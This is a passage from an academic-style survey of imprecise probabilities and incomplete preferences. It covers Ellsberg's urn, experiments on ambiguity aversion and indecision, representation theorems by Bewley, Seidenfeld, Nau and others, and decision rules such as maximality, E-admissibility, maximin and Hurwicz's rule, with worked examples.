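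Suppose each of a hospital's two backup generators has a probability of 0.1 of failing on a cold night. The probability that both fail could be anywhere from 0, if they never fail together, to 0.1, if they always do. Assuming independence gives 0.01, as does maximising entropy, but the hospital's engineers may have no evidence that the failures are independent.

But a precise agent does not have to assume independence. It might give a probability of 0.9 to the generators being independent and 0.1 to their sharing a fault that always makes them fail together. The probability of a double failure is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019. This seems a better reply than maximum entropy, because the agent accounts for the possible connection and still has a single probability. Someone who favours sets of probabilities will ask where the 0.1 for a shared fault came from. If the engineers have no evidence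 about such a fault, this raises the same dispute about suspending judgement as before.

### Disagreement within a group

Levi argues that a set of probabilities represents a divided group better than any single distribution. Averaging the members' opinions can lose a judgement of independence they all share, as in the earlier example of two coin tosses. It can also lose a shared preference. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that when members differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no compromise with a new probability and a new utility function respects every preference they share.

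For example, a town might build a dam that will help farmers if the summer is dry and help boaters if it is wet. Ann gives a dry summer a probability of 0.8, and values help for farmers at 1 and help for boaters at −1. Bob gives a dry summer a probability of 0.2 and has the opposite values. The dam's expected value is 0.6 for each of them, so if they both value leaving the river alone at 0.5, they both want the dam. But an agent with the average of their probabilities and values would give a dry summer a probability of 0.5 and help for either group a value of 0, so it would leave the river alone.

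A defender of precise probabilities can reasonably say that the group has no special reason to respect this agreement, since Ann and Bob both want the dam only because they expect different summers. If they settled that factual disagreement, one of them would change sides. The example is also awkward for Levi, who pairs every probability with every utility. With Ann's probabilities and Bob's values, the dam is worth −0.6, so on Levi's model the group doesn't unanimously prefer it. To preserve the shared preference, a model must keep each member's probabilities together with that member's values.

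The argument is also about groups. An individual who learns that others disagree can treat their opinions as evidence and arrive at a new precise probability. Lee Elkin and Gregory Wheeler argue that people who disagree but consider each other equally reliable should instead move to an imprecise probability.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many people find reasonable but that no precise agent can make. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. One marble will be drawn, and each of the four bets below pays 1 if the marble is one of the colours listed. The last column uses the set of all probability distributions compatible with this information.

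| Bet wins on | Red drawn | Blue drawn | Yellow drawn | Expected value across the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on blue, but the bet on blue or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. In both cases they choose the bet whose chances they know, a tendency that economists call ambiguity aversion. Let r, b and y be a precise agent's probabilities for the three colours. The first preference requires r > b, but the second requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r, so no distribution satisfies both. Risk aversion does not explain these preferences, because all four bets have the same prize and a precise agent wants the best chance of winning it.

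A credal set also needs a decision rule stronger than unanimity preference to produce these preferences. Under unanimity preference, the agent is undecided in both choices, because each bet is better according to some probabilities in the set. One stronger rule, maximin, selects the bet with the better worst case, which yields both common choices. Katie Steele adds that the explanation works only if the agent's beliefs are indeterminate in Levi's sense. If the set listed candidates for one hidden distribution, that distribution would have to justify both choices, and no single distribution can.

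The common choices look odd when considered together. The bet on red and the bet on blue or yellow pay a total of exactly 1, whatever the colour of the marble, and so do the two rejected bets. Someone paid for both choices on the same draw would therefore get the same amount by reversing them. If a fair coin decides which one of the choices is paid, reversing them still doesn't change the chance of winning, because either pair of bets wins with a probability of exactly 1/2. The unknown proportion matters only to someone who considers each choice in isolation.

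Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009) explain the choices without giving up precise probabilities. In ordinary life, people who offer us bets often have some advantage over us, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people remain suspicious of such offers in the laboratory. Offered a bet on blue, a suspicious person might think blue has a probability of only 0.2. Offered a bet on red or yellow, the same person might instead think yellow has a probability of 0.2, which gives this bet about a 0.53 chance of winning and the bet on blue or yellow a 0.67 chance. The choices then reflect two different precise beliefs, each a sensible response to the offer.

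Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference*, presents evidence that subjects may avoid ambiguous bets because, in a typical experiment, somebody else knows what is in the urn and they do not. When Chen removed this difference in information but left the chances unknown, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet.

### How common are Ellsberg choices?

Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets, who surveyed 39 experiments of this type in 2015, report that on average slightly more than half of subjects count as ambiguity averse. Some designs overstate the effect because they offer only a single choice. Someone who prefers red to blue in that choice may just think there are few blue marbles, and only the second choice can rule this out.

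Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) used a more sensitive test in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, varying the proportion of red balls in the urn to find where each subject became indifferent between a bet with known chances and one with unknown chances. A precise agent that considers blue and yellow equally likely is indifferent in both of Ellsberg's choices when a third of the balls are red. An agent following the maximin rule prefers the bet on red to the bet on blue whenever the urn contains any red balls, and in the other choice becomes indifferent only when half are red. Binmore and colleagues were surprised to find that treating the unknown colours as equally likely predicted behaviour substantially better than the other principles they tested. Ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary effect.

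Attitudes also vary with the kind of bet. People tend to avoid unknown chances when a gain is fairly likely, but are often neutral or even attracted to them when a gain is unlikely. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann note that many economic theories of ambiguity are about rare events and losses, which the standard urn experiment does not test. *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored* reports that people are closer to neutral when the uncertainty is natural than when it comes from an urn. Trautmann and van de Kuilen's review, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), found mixed results on how attitudes in the laboratory relate to behaviour elsewhere. So urn experiments may be a poor guide to how people handle the uncertainties they usually face.

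### Telling indecision from indifference

Ellsberg choices express strict preferences, so they are not direct evidence of indecision. Other experimenters have looked for indecision directly by letting subjects avoid choosing.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) offered subjects 15 euros for drawing a ball of a colour they had picked in advance. One urn held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. The other had a known mix, which changed by five balls at a time over 21 choices. In each choice, subjects could pick an urn or let a fair random device pick for them. This works much like the small-improvement test. Someone who puts a single value on the unknown urn can be indifferent between the urns at one mix at most, and five more winning balls in the known urn should make them prefer it. But 48% of the subjects chose to randomise at least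 twice, and most of these did so in consecutive choices.

In a second experiment, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure 7.50 euros, and 90% of subjects randomised at most once, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the first result. In a third, they raised the prize for the unknown urn to 20 euros. An agent whose probabilities of winning run from 0.33 to 0.47 should then be undecided at higher known chances of winning than before, and subjects' randomising did shift in that direction. The samples were small, though, and the main analysis of the first experiment left out 20 of the 55 subjects because they had made choices that could not be to their advantage. Cettolin and Riedl report similar results for the full group.

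Their subjects also remained moderately averse to the unknown urn, even though they could choose which colour to bet on, so nobody could have rigged the urn against them. This is evidence against the simplest version of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation, but not against Chen's, because the colleague who had filled the urn knew what was in it.

People with complete preferences may also like to randomise, because a coin flip between the urns leaves them less exposed to the unknown mix than choosing the unknown urn does. Cettolin and Riedl (2019) added a task to separate the two explanations in the published version of the study, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*. Of the subjects who had randomised repeatedly, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted either explanation. So the behaviour of roughly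 a quarter of all subjects points to indecision alone.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 online subjects to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Subjects could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or answer "don't know." An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from their other answers and used the estimate to choose a gamble for them. Although 39% of subjects answered "don't know" at least once, only about 3% of all comparisons got that answer. Subjects seemed to understand the options, since 93% ranked a gamble the same as itself, and the pairs they answered "don't know" about tended to differ more than the pairs they ranked the same.

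These results, however, give little support to credal sets. Of the subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported some indecision, but so did 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new subjects the exact probability, 37% still reported some indecision. They conclude that the indecision came mostly from unsettled tastes, such as not knowing how much risk to accept. This is hard to reconcile with Cettolin and Riedl's second experiment, in which subjects also had to weigh risk against a sure amount but hardly ever randomised more than once. Those comparisons may have been easier because one option was a sure amount.

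In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) asked 218 subjects to bet on which of two shapes was larger. Both bets paid the same, so a preference between them could depend only on beliefs, not tastes. In each of twelve rounds, subjects stated what known chance of winning they considered equivalent to each bet, as a number or a range, and then chose a bet or a mixture of the two. They gave at least one range in 41% of rounds and mixed the bets in 63%. Of the rounds with mixing, 32% fitted indifference, 38% fitted complete preferences with a taste for hedging, and 30% fitted neither. Halevy and colleagues attribute this last group to incomplete preferences.

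Subjects' answers about two pairs of shapes show the difference between indifference and indecision. Subjects identified the larger of two squares 58% of the time and the larger of two rectangles 55% of the time, so the tasks were about equally hard. For the squares, half of the subjects considered each bet equivalent to a chance of exactly 0.5, and 32% gave a range. For the rectangles, whose height and width both varied, only 18% gave 0.5 for both bets, and 54% gave a range. An agent with a single probability for each bet and the same chance of being right would have no reason to treat the two pairs so differently.

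### What people's choices can show about rationality

A principle can be right even if experiments find that many people violate it. Many people also seem to violate transitivity, and few theorists would give it up for that reason. Kaplan argues that completeness is the wrong ideal, however people behave, because an agent with exact probabilities for everything is "not giving evidence its due". He says that if people were merely unable to have complete preferences, completeness could still serve as an ideal.

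People's choices after reflection are better evidence than their first choices, because people usually correct a careless mistake once someone points it out. Ellsberg reported that some of his subjects kept to their choices after he had shown them the conflict with expected utility theory, because the choices still seemed sensible. But such choices could also come from a habit of suspecting whoever offers a bet, and that habit could persist after reflection too, especially in someone who had never noticed it.

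Experiments can also test whether reported indecision is only confusion. Costa‐Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) had subjects choose between real goods, and let some of them put off a choice for a small fee. When these subjects did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than those of subjects who always had to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti likewise found far more violations of transitivity when they removed the "don't know" option. Halevy and colleagues object that people may defer for other reasons, such as wanting to keep their options open or to learn more first. Still, some of the incoherence in people's choices seems to come from making them answer when they have no preference, so people who can leave some comparisons open may be more consistent than those who must settle them all.

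## When do incomplete preferences amount to a set of probabilities?

An agent can have incomplete preferences without having anything like a credal set. For instance, it might compare only options it has met before. Representation theorems identify which incomplete preferences fit a set of probabilities, a set of utility functions, or both. Hill (2016) describes the usual method, roughly, as dropping completeness, keeping the other standard axioms, and replacing the single probability or utility function with a set. This works well when only the agent's beliefs are unsettled, but some of the other axioms have to change if its tastes are unsettled too.

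### Acts that pay in lotteries

Most of these theorems use Anscombe and Aumann's (1963) framework, in which an act assigns a lottery to each state. The chances in each lottery are agreed on, but no probabilities are given for the states. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) gives the example of an act that yields an even chance of $10 or $20 if the Republicans win the next presidential election, and otherwise a 0.25 chance of $5 and a 0.75 chance of $10. An act is constant if it assigns the same lottery to every state.

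We can mix two acts state by state. The mixture af + (1 − a)g gives f's lottery with chance a and g's lottery with chance 1 − a, whichever state is actual. Anscombe and Aumann's main axioms are then roughly as follows:

- **Order:** preference is transitive and complete.
- **Independence:** the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers af + (1 − a)h to ag + (1 − a)h, for any act h and any a strictly between 0 and 1.
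- **Continuity:** a small enough change to either option does not overturn a strict preference.
- **State-independence:** the agent ranks lotteries in the same way whichever state it takes to be actual.

An agent that satisfies these axioms has one probability distribution over the states and one utility function, and it prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

### Bewley's theorem

The economist Truman Bewley wanted to make precise Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. In work that he first circulated in 1986, Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, drops completeness for acts in general but keeps it for lotteries when the agent knows the state. He also assumes that the agent prefers an act that is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. He proves that the agent then has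 a utility function u and a closed, convex set M of distributions over the states such that

f ≻ g exactly when Σ p(s) u(f(s)) > Σ p(s) u(g(s)) for every p in M.

Here f(s) is the lottery that f gives in state s, and u(f(s)) is its expected utility. This is unanimity preference. Bewley does not claim the result is original, and says that earlier work by Aumann, Smith and Walley contains essentially the same proofs.

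He begins by turning lotteries into numbers. Because the agent can compare all lotteries in a known state, it considers each lottery exactly as good as some chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise. That chance is the lottery's utility. Each act then becomes a gamble with a utility for each state, and he only has to find the probabilities of the states.

Independence implies that only the difference between two gambles matters. If we mix f and g each half and half with −g, the first mixture is (f − g)/2 and the second pays nothing in any state, so the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers (f − g)/2 to nothing. By mixing gambles with nothing, Bewley also shows that an agent that prefers a gamble to nothing prefers every positive multiple of it to nothing. So we can work out all the agent's preferences from the gambles it prefers to nothing. These are the desirable gambles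 of Walley's theory.

In the coin example, we can draw each change as a point (h, t), where h is the payoff on heads and t is the payoff on tails. The agent welcomes every change in the upper right quarter, where it gains whichever way the coin lands. If it welcomes two changes, it also welcomes any mixture of them, again by independence. The welcome changes therefore form a convex cone, which here is a wedge with its tip at the origin.

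When the probability of heads, p, runs from 0.3 to 0.7, one edge of the cone passes through (7, −3) and the other through (−3, 7). Gaining 7 on heads and losing 3 on tails breaks even at p = 0.3, and the agent welcomes anything slightly better. Losing 3 on heads and gaining 7 on tails breaks even at p = 0.7. Each edge therefore lies on the line of changes that break even under one of the two extreme distributions. For any p between 0.3 and 0.7, the break-even line touches the cone only at the origin, but for any p outside that range it cuts through the cone. At p = 0.2, for example, the change (8, −3) has an expected value of −0.8, although the agent welcomes it, so 0.2 cannot belong to the set.

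The opposite wedge contains the changes the agent would pay to avoid, and the other two wedges contain the changes it is undecided about. X pays 10 on heads and Y pays 10 on tails, so replacing Y with X is the change (10, −10), which falls in one of the undecided wedges. Adding a bonus to X moves this point up and to the right, and a bonus of 4 brings it to the edge of the cone at (14, −6). If the agent's preferences were complete, the cone would fill half of the diagram, its edges would form one straight line, and there would be a single probability.

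With more than two states, Bewley uses the same argument, with planes in place of lines. By a standard theorem of geometry, enough planes through the origin, each with the cone entirely on one side, determine the cone exactly. The cone may have many faces or be round, so the lower and upper probabilities of events may not be enough to describe it.

The set M is unique only among closed, convex sets because, as Walley pointed out, a credal set and its convex hull give the same preferences between any two gambles. The utility function is unique once we have chosen its zero and unit.

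Bewley wanted a theory of this kind partly because people often disagree about joint decisions but seldom bet on who is right. Suppose two people with the same aims and information would choose differently. If each has a single probability distribution, the distributions must differ, and some bet should then appeal to both. But if one gives heads a probability range from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other a range from 0.5 to 0.9, there is no price at which both would want to bet. Bewley also assumes that people keep to the status quo unless they prefer an alternative, so these two do not bet. He considers whether people instead avoid betting because they suspect each other of having secret information, but finds this hard to reconcile with how fond they usually are of their own decisions.

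He does not claim that people satisfy the axioms, and he thinks half of the theorem is enough for economics. Under that half, if an agent prefers f to g, every distribution in its set should favour f, but the agent may be undecided about some pairs even when all its distributions agree on them.

### Incomplete tastes

Bewley's agent can always compare lotteries with known chances, but many people apparently cannot, since many of Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects reported some indecision even when they knew the exact probability. A credal set cannot represent indecision between two constant acts, because each act's expected utility is the same under every distribution in the set. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø 2022) describes a patient choosing between a treatment that should add 20 years of life at 70% quality and one that should add 15 years at 90% quality. The patient may know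 all the relevant chances and still have no clear preference.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in 1944 that a theory without completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility". Aumann remarked in 1962 that the details had never been published and that he could not see how to work them out. His own approach uses a single utility function. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the first has the higher expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent, the two have equal expected utility. But one lottery may also have the higher expected utility when the agent is undecided between them, so a higher expected utility does not imply a preference.

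For example, suppose an agent cannot decide whether to value an amount of money x at x or at √x, which would make it more cautious. A lottery with an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth a sure 50 under the first function and a sure 25 under the second, so the agent is undecided between the lottery and any sure amount from 25 to 50. The function x + 10√x is a utility function of Aumann's kind for this agent, and under it the lottery is worth a sure 38.2. Someone who knew only this function would wrongly infer that the agent preferred the lottery to a sure 30.

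Dubra and colleagues represent the whole preference relation with a set of utility functions. They drop completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, keep independence, and slightly strengthen continuity. Their continuity axiom requires that if the agent weakly prefers each lottery in one sequence to the matching lottery in another, it also weakly prefers the limit of the first sequence to the limit of the second. When the prizes form a compact space, such as amounts of money from 0 to 100, these axioms hold exactly when there is a closed, convex set U of continuous utility functions such that the agent weakly prefers p to q if and only if p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every function in U.

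The set can be very large. If an agent knows only that it prefers more money to less, its set contains every increasing utility function. It prefers one lottery to another only when the first gives at least as good a chance of exceeding every amount and a better chance of exceeding some amount. Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance.

Dubra and colleagues also show to what extent the set is unique. The set still represents the same preferences if we multiply one of its utility functions by a positive number, add a constant to one, or include weighted averages of functions already in the set. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations, together with taking limits, generate the same collection from both.

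### Unsettled beliefs and tastes together

Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, identify the agents whose indecision comes from only one of these sources. They replace completeness with a weaker property, partial completeness. If an agent's preferences satisfy independence and continuity, they are partially complete exactly when we can represent them by either a set of distributions with one utility function or one distribution with a set of utility functions.

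Seidenfeld and colleagues allow for such agents. They keep independence, but otherwise require only that strict preference be transitive and that no act be preferred to itself. They find that they must drop the usual continuity axiom, which says that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer B to some mixture of A and C, and some other mixture of A and C to B. For example, suppose the utility of a prize could be anything strictly between 0, the utility of the worst prize, and 1, the utility of the best. The agent prefers the best prize to this one, and this one to the worst. But every mixture of the best and worst prizes is better than this prize under some utility functions and worse under others, so the agent cannot compare the prize with any mixture. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use a weaker axiom about sequences of acts.

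An agent who satisfies these axioms can be represented by a set of functions, each of which assigns an expected utility to every act. With two more axioms in place of state-independence, each function comes close to being a pair of a probability distribution and a utility function. The set of pairs can have a strange shape. For example, if two people differ in both beliefs and values, the set that represents exactly the strict preferences they share contains only their own two pairs.

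We can see why by averaging the two pairs in one of their examples, restated here in terms of the weather. The first pair gives rain a probability of 0.1 and the prize a utility of 0.1. The second gives rain a probability of 0.3 and the prize a utility of 0.4. Choice depends on the product of probability and utility in each state, so we average the products and then work out what the average implies.

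| | Probability of rain | Value of prize if it rains | Value of prize if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second pair | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Even average | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.231 |

The average respects every preference that the two pairs share, but it makes the prize worth more in the rain than in dry weather, so it does not correspond to any distribution paired with one fixed utility function. Because the set of pairs is not convex, Seidenfeld and colleagues cannot use Bewley's geometric argument. They instead extend the incomplete preferences step by step until the preferences are complete.

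The same example shows why they can only come close to fixed utilities. Suppose the agent also strictly prefers the prize to a 0.1 chance of the best prize, and strictly prefers a 0.4 chance of the best prize to the prize. Under the first pair, the prize and the 0.1 chance are tied. Under the second, the prize and the 0.4 chance are tied. Neither pair therefore fits the agent's preferences any longer. The averages of the two pairs still fit, and those closest to either original pair give the prize almost the same value in both states.

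Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, obtains a simpler result by assuming finitely many states and prizes and starting from weak preference. Without completeness or state-independence, he can represent the agent by a convex set of functions in which the value of a prize may depend on the state. According to *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, this is similar to representing the agent by a set of desirable gambles. When preferences are complete, adding state-independence makes the value of each prize the same in every state, but Nau shows that when they are incomplete, it guarantees this only for at least one function in the set, not for all of them.

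The usual axiom has less effect because it extends preferences between constant acts from one event to others, and an agent with incomplete preferences may have few such preferences. In one of Nau's examples, the agent's stated preferences and the usual axioms establish a lower bound of only 0.5 on the expected utility of a certain act. The lowest value among all pairs that fit those preferences is about 0.564. Nau proposes a stronger state-independence axiom, which also covers preferences between mixtures that include constant acts on an event. Applying it once raises the bound to 0.54, and applying it repeatedly moves the bound towards 0.564. With this axiom, unanimity among a set of pairs fully determines the agent's preferences.

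Seidenfeld suggested keeping the usual axiom and reasoning indirectly. If preferring g to f would violate the axioms given the agent's existing preferences, we conclude that the agent weakly prefers f to g. This gives the same bound of 0.564 in Nau's example, but it attributes preferences to the agent that the axioms do not directly imply. That seems harder to justify for an agent that really is undecided than for one that has yet to work out its own preferences.

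Levi's model pairs every distribution in one set with every utility function in another. Nau (2006) thought this arrangement lacked a compelling axiomatic basis, though he saw that it arises naturally when someone assesses probabilities and utilities independently. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, later gave two axiomatisations of models with sets of both, and Karni and Vierø credit them with axioms for Levi's model. Bewley's model is the special case with one utility function, and another special case has one distribution.

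In Karni and Vierø's account, strict preference is transitive but need not be negatively transitive. Negative transitivity requires that if the agent does not prefer f to g, and does not prefer g to h, then it does not prefer f to h. The small-improvement test shows why the account must drop this requirement. The agent facing the coin does not prefer X + 1 to Y, and does not prefer Y to X, but it prefers X + 1 to X.

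Pairing every probability with every utility function suits a single agent whose uncertainty about the world is unrelated to its conflicting values. It suits a group less well because it can lose a preference that all the members share, as the dam example showed. Borie's *Expected Utility in Savage's Framework without the Completeness Axiom* derives both kinds of set in Leonard Savage's older framework, in which acts lead directly to outcomes instead of to lotteries.

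### When the value of a prize depends on the state

Even when preferences fit one of these models exactly, they may not show which part of the model represents belief. For example, a farmer might give a drought next summer a probability of exactly 0.5. She knows that an extra pound might matter more to her in a drought, because she would have less income, or might matter less, because there would be little worth buying for the farm. She has not decided how to weigh these considerations, so for her the ratio of a pound's value in a drought to its value in a normal year could be any number k from 3/7 to 7/3.

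A small bet that pays her h pounds in a drought and t pounds otherwise is worth 0.5kh + 0.5t. Dividing by 0.5k + 0.5, which does not change whether the bet is worth taking, gives a normal year a weight of 1/(k + 1) and drought a weight of k/(k + 1), which runs from 0.3 to 0.7. She therefore accepts and rejects exactly the same small bets as someone who values money equally in both states and whose probability for drought spans that range. A credal set would represent her preferences perfectly, even though her beliefs are precise.

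The state-independence axiom does not rule her out, because she ranks small amounts of money the same way in both states. Nau concludes that assigning prizes the same utility in every state is "ultimately arbitrary and untestable" if we have only preferences to go on. The problem arises even for agents with complete preferences. Savage's theorem yields exactly one pair of a probability distribution and a utility function. But Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that we can take this distribution to be the agent's degrees of belief only if we also assume that each outcome has the same value in every state. They add that this assumption cannot be stated in terms of preferences between acts.

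One way to avoid the problem is to start from judgements of likelihood. Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, consider an agent that judges some events to be at least as likely as others but leaves some pairs unranked. They give conditions under which there is a set of distributions such that the agent judges one event at least as likely as another exactly when every distribution in the set gives it at least as high a probability. These judgements don't involve prizes, so the value of prizes cannot distort the result. But if we learn the judgements by offering bets, the problem in the farmer's case returns. Asking the farmer directly would help, which is another reason to think that choices alone do not reveal an agent's state of mind.

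### How incomplete are an agent's preferences?

Karni and Vierø propose separate measures of how incomplete an agent's beliefs, tastes and overall preferences are. For beliefs about an event, they have the agent compare a bet on the event with lotteries that have the same prizes and known chances of winning. Cettolin and Riedl's subjects made similar comparisons between urns. The measure is the width of the range of winning chances over which the agent is undecided. For the coin, this range runs from 0.3 to 0.7, so the measure is 0.4. Karni and Vierø prove that the measure equals the difference between the event's upper and lower probabilities, whatever the prizes, when every distribution in the agent's set is paired with every one of its utility functions.

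One measure of the incompleteness of tastes compares a lottery with sure amounts of money. An agent that hesitates between valuing x units of money at x and at √x is undecided between an even chance of 100 or nothing and any sure amount from 25 to 50. The measure for that lottery is the width of this range, 25. A similar measure of overall incompleteness compares a bet on an event with sure amounts, because that comparison depends on both beliefs and tastes.

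The two sources interact. Suppose a bet pays 100 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and an agent's probabilities for the event range from 0.1 to 0.5. The table shows, for different attitudes to risk, the sure amounts for which the agent is undecided between the amount and the bet.

| How the agent values money | Sure amounts over which it is undecided | Overall measure |
|---|---|---|
| At x | 10 to 50 | 40 |
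| At √x | 1 to 25 | 24 |
| Undecided between x and √x | 1 to 50 | 49 |

The agents in the first two rows have equally incomplete beliefs and fully settled tastes, but their overall measures differ because the more cautious agent values every chance of winning less. The agent in the last row gets its highest value from the most favourable probability and the bolder utility function, and its lowest value from the least favourable probability and the more cautious utility function. Its overall measure is therefore not a simple sum of its incompleteness in beliefs and its incompleteness in tastes for any one lottery. Attitudes to risk hardly matter when the stakes are very small, and Karni and Vierø show that the overall measure divided by the stakes approaches the measure for beliefs as the stakes shrink.

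Karni and Vierø find that an investor with more incomplete beliefs and tastes has at least as wide a range of portfolios that she might choose, and is slower to trade when prices change. For example, suppose a risk-averse investor gives each of two states a probability from 0.3 to 0.7, and holds equal amounts of two securities, each of which pays one dollar in a different state. If the ratio of their prices is between 3/7 and 7/3, no other portfolio she can afford is better under every probability in her range, so she may keep what she has. If she gave each state a probability of exactly 0.5, this would be true only if the two prices were equal.

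These methods cannot separate belief from taste when the value of a prize depends on the state. The farmer would be undecided between a small bet on drought and lotteries whose chances of winning run from 0.3 to 0.7. The methods would therefore assign an imprecision of 0.4 to the farmer's beliefs, even though those beliefs are precise.

### Whether the gaps are rational, and where they come from

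Bewley presents his theorems only to show that incomplete preferences are compatible with strong standards of rationality. They address the worry that an agent without complete preferences would have no orderly preferences at all. But someone who thinks rational agents must compare every pair of options can accept all of the theorems, because each one assumes that the agent's preferences have gaps and then describes the preferences it does have.

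Bewley defends the gaps by defining a rational person as someone who does the best she can, using reason and all the available information, to further her own interests and values. Where she has no preference, she has no aim that her choice could fail to serve. He denies that every choice must serve a preference, since that would imply that people do what they want even when they act under threats of violence. But he accepts that, on his definition, a person without any objectives is trivially both rational and irrational. The definition also does not settle whether someone with enough evidence and time to form a preference ought to form one. Kaplan's argument that precise beliefs can go beyond the evidence gives a better reason for leaving some comparisons open, and it does not depend on any of these theorems.

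The theorems also don't establish where a particular gap comes from. Bewley's theorem traces every gap to belief only because he assumes that the agent's tastes are complete. We can test this assumption by offering the agent pairs of constant acts, since indecision between two of them cannot come from beliefs about the states. If the agent can compare every such pair, belief is a more plausible source of its other gaps, although the farmer example shows that this is not certain.

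Some gaps may be in our information rather than in the agent's preferences. Nau lists partial knowledge of someone's preferences as one reason to do without completeness. Suppose an agent gives heads a probability of exactly 0.46, and an observer has learned only that the agent considers X + 5 at least as good as Y, and Y + 5 at least as good as X. Those two preferences and their consequences satisfy Nau's axioms, and they fit every probability from 0.25 to 0.75. The observer would get the same set from an agent whose beliefs were indeterminate over that range. If the observer then asks both agents to compare X + 1 with Y, the precise agent prefers X + 1, while the other remains undecided.

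## How can an agent choose when its probabilities disagree?

An agent that is undecided between two options may still have to take one, and unanimity preference does not determine which. Theorists have therefore proposed rules for choosing with a whole credal set. We can compare six of these rules using the coin whose probability of heads, p, ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent must take one of four options, including the gambles A and B, which earlier sections called X and Y.

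| Option | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected value | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10p | 3 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10p | 3 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 9.5 | −0.5 | 10p − 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

### Six rules

Interval dominance rejects an option only if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. The highest lower expectation in the table is 4, and no option has an upper expectation below 4, so the rule keeps all four options. It keeps even D, which pays 0.5 less than A whichever way the coin lands, because it compares only the ranges of expected values. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) avoids this by first discarding any option that pays less than another in some state and never pays more.

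Maximality permits an option unless a single alternative is better at every p. It rejects D, because A is better by 0.5 at every p. It keeps A and B, since each is better than the other in half of the range. It also keeps C, which is worth more than A when p is below 0.4 and more than B when p is above 0.6.

E-admissibility permits an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. A is best when p is at least 0.5, and B is best when p is at most 0.5. The better of A and B is always worth at least 5, so C is never best, and the rule permits only A and B.

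Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the option with the highest lower expectation, which is C, even though C does not maximize expected value under any distribution in the set. Under the maximax rule, the agent chooses the option with the highest upper expectation, so A and B tie at 7.

Leonid Hurwicz's rule is a compromise between maximin and maximax. The agent chooses a weight α from 0 to 1 and gives each option a score of

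α × upper expectation + (1 − α) × lower expectation.

A and B both score 3 + 4α, C scores 4, and D scores 2.5 + 4α. The agent chooses C if α is below 0.25. If α is above 0.25, it chooses A or B, with no preference between them. Setting α to 0 gives the maximin rule, and setting it to 1 gives maximax.

### How the rules are related

Troffaes proves that every maximax choice is E-admissible, every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. A maximax choice reaches its upper expectation under some distribution. No other option can be worth more under that distribution, because none has a higher upper expectation, so the maximax choice is E-admissible. An E-admissible option is best under some distribution, so no alternative can beat it under all of them, and it is therefore maximal. If one option's whole range of expectations lies above another's, it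 beats the other under every distribution, so interval dominance never rules out a maximal option.

A maximin choice is always maximal, because an alternative that beat it under every distribution would have a higher lower expectation. The same reasoning applies to Hurwicz's rule. But a maximin choice need not be E-admissible, as C shows.

The rules differ further in Troffaes's own example, where a coin's probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7 and the agent chooses among six options. Interval dominance leaves five of them, maximality four and E-admissibility three. Maximin picks a sure payment of 2.35, which is not E-admissible, and maximax picks a gamble that pays 4 on tails.

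The rules also differ in how much calculation they need. With n options, interval dominance requires n lower and n upper expectations, while maximality requires n² − n lower expectations, one for each ordered pair. For 100 options, interval dominance takes 200 calculations and maximality takes 9,900. Since interval dominance never rejects a maximal or an E-admissible option, Troffaes suggests using it first to shorten the list.

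### Randomising between options

Suppose the agent can also toss a second coin, which it knows is fair, and take A on heads and B on tails. Call this option R. Its expected value is half of 10p plus half of 10 − 10p, which is 5 for every p. R is therefore better than C under every distribution, so none of the six rules permits C.

| Rule | Choice from A, B, C and D | Choice with R added |
|---|---|---|
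| Interval dominance | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, R |
| Maximality | A, B, C | A, B, R |
| E-admissibility | A, B | A, B, R |
| Maximin | C | R |
| Maximax | A, B | A, B |
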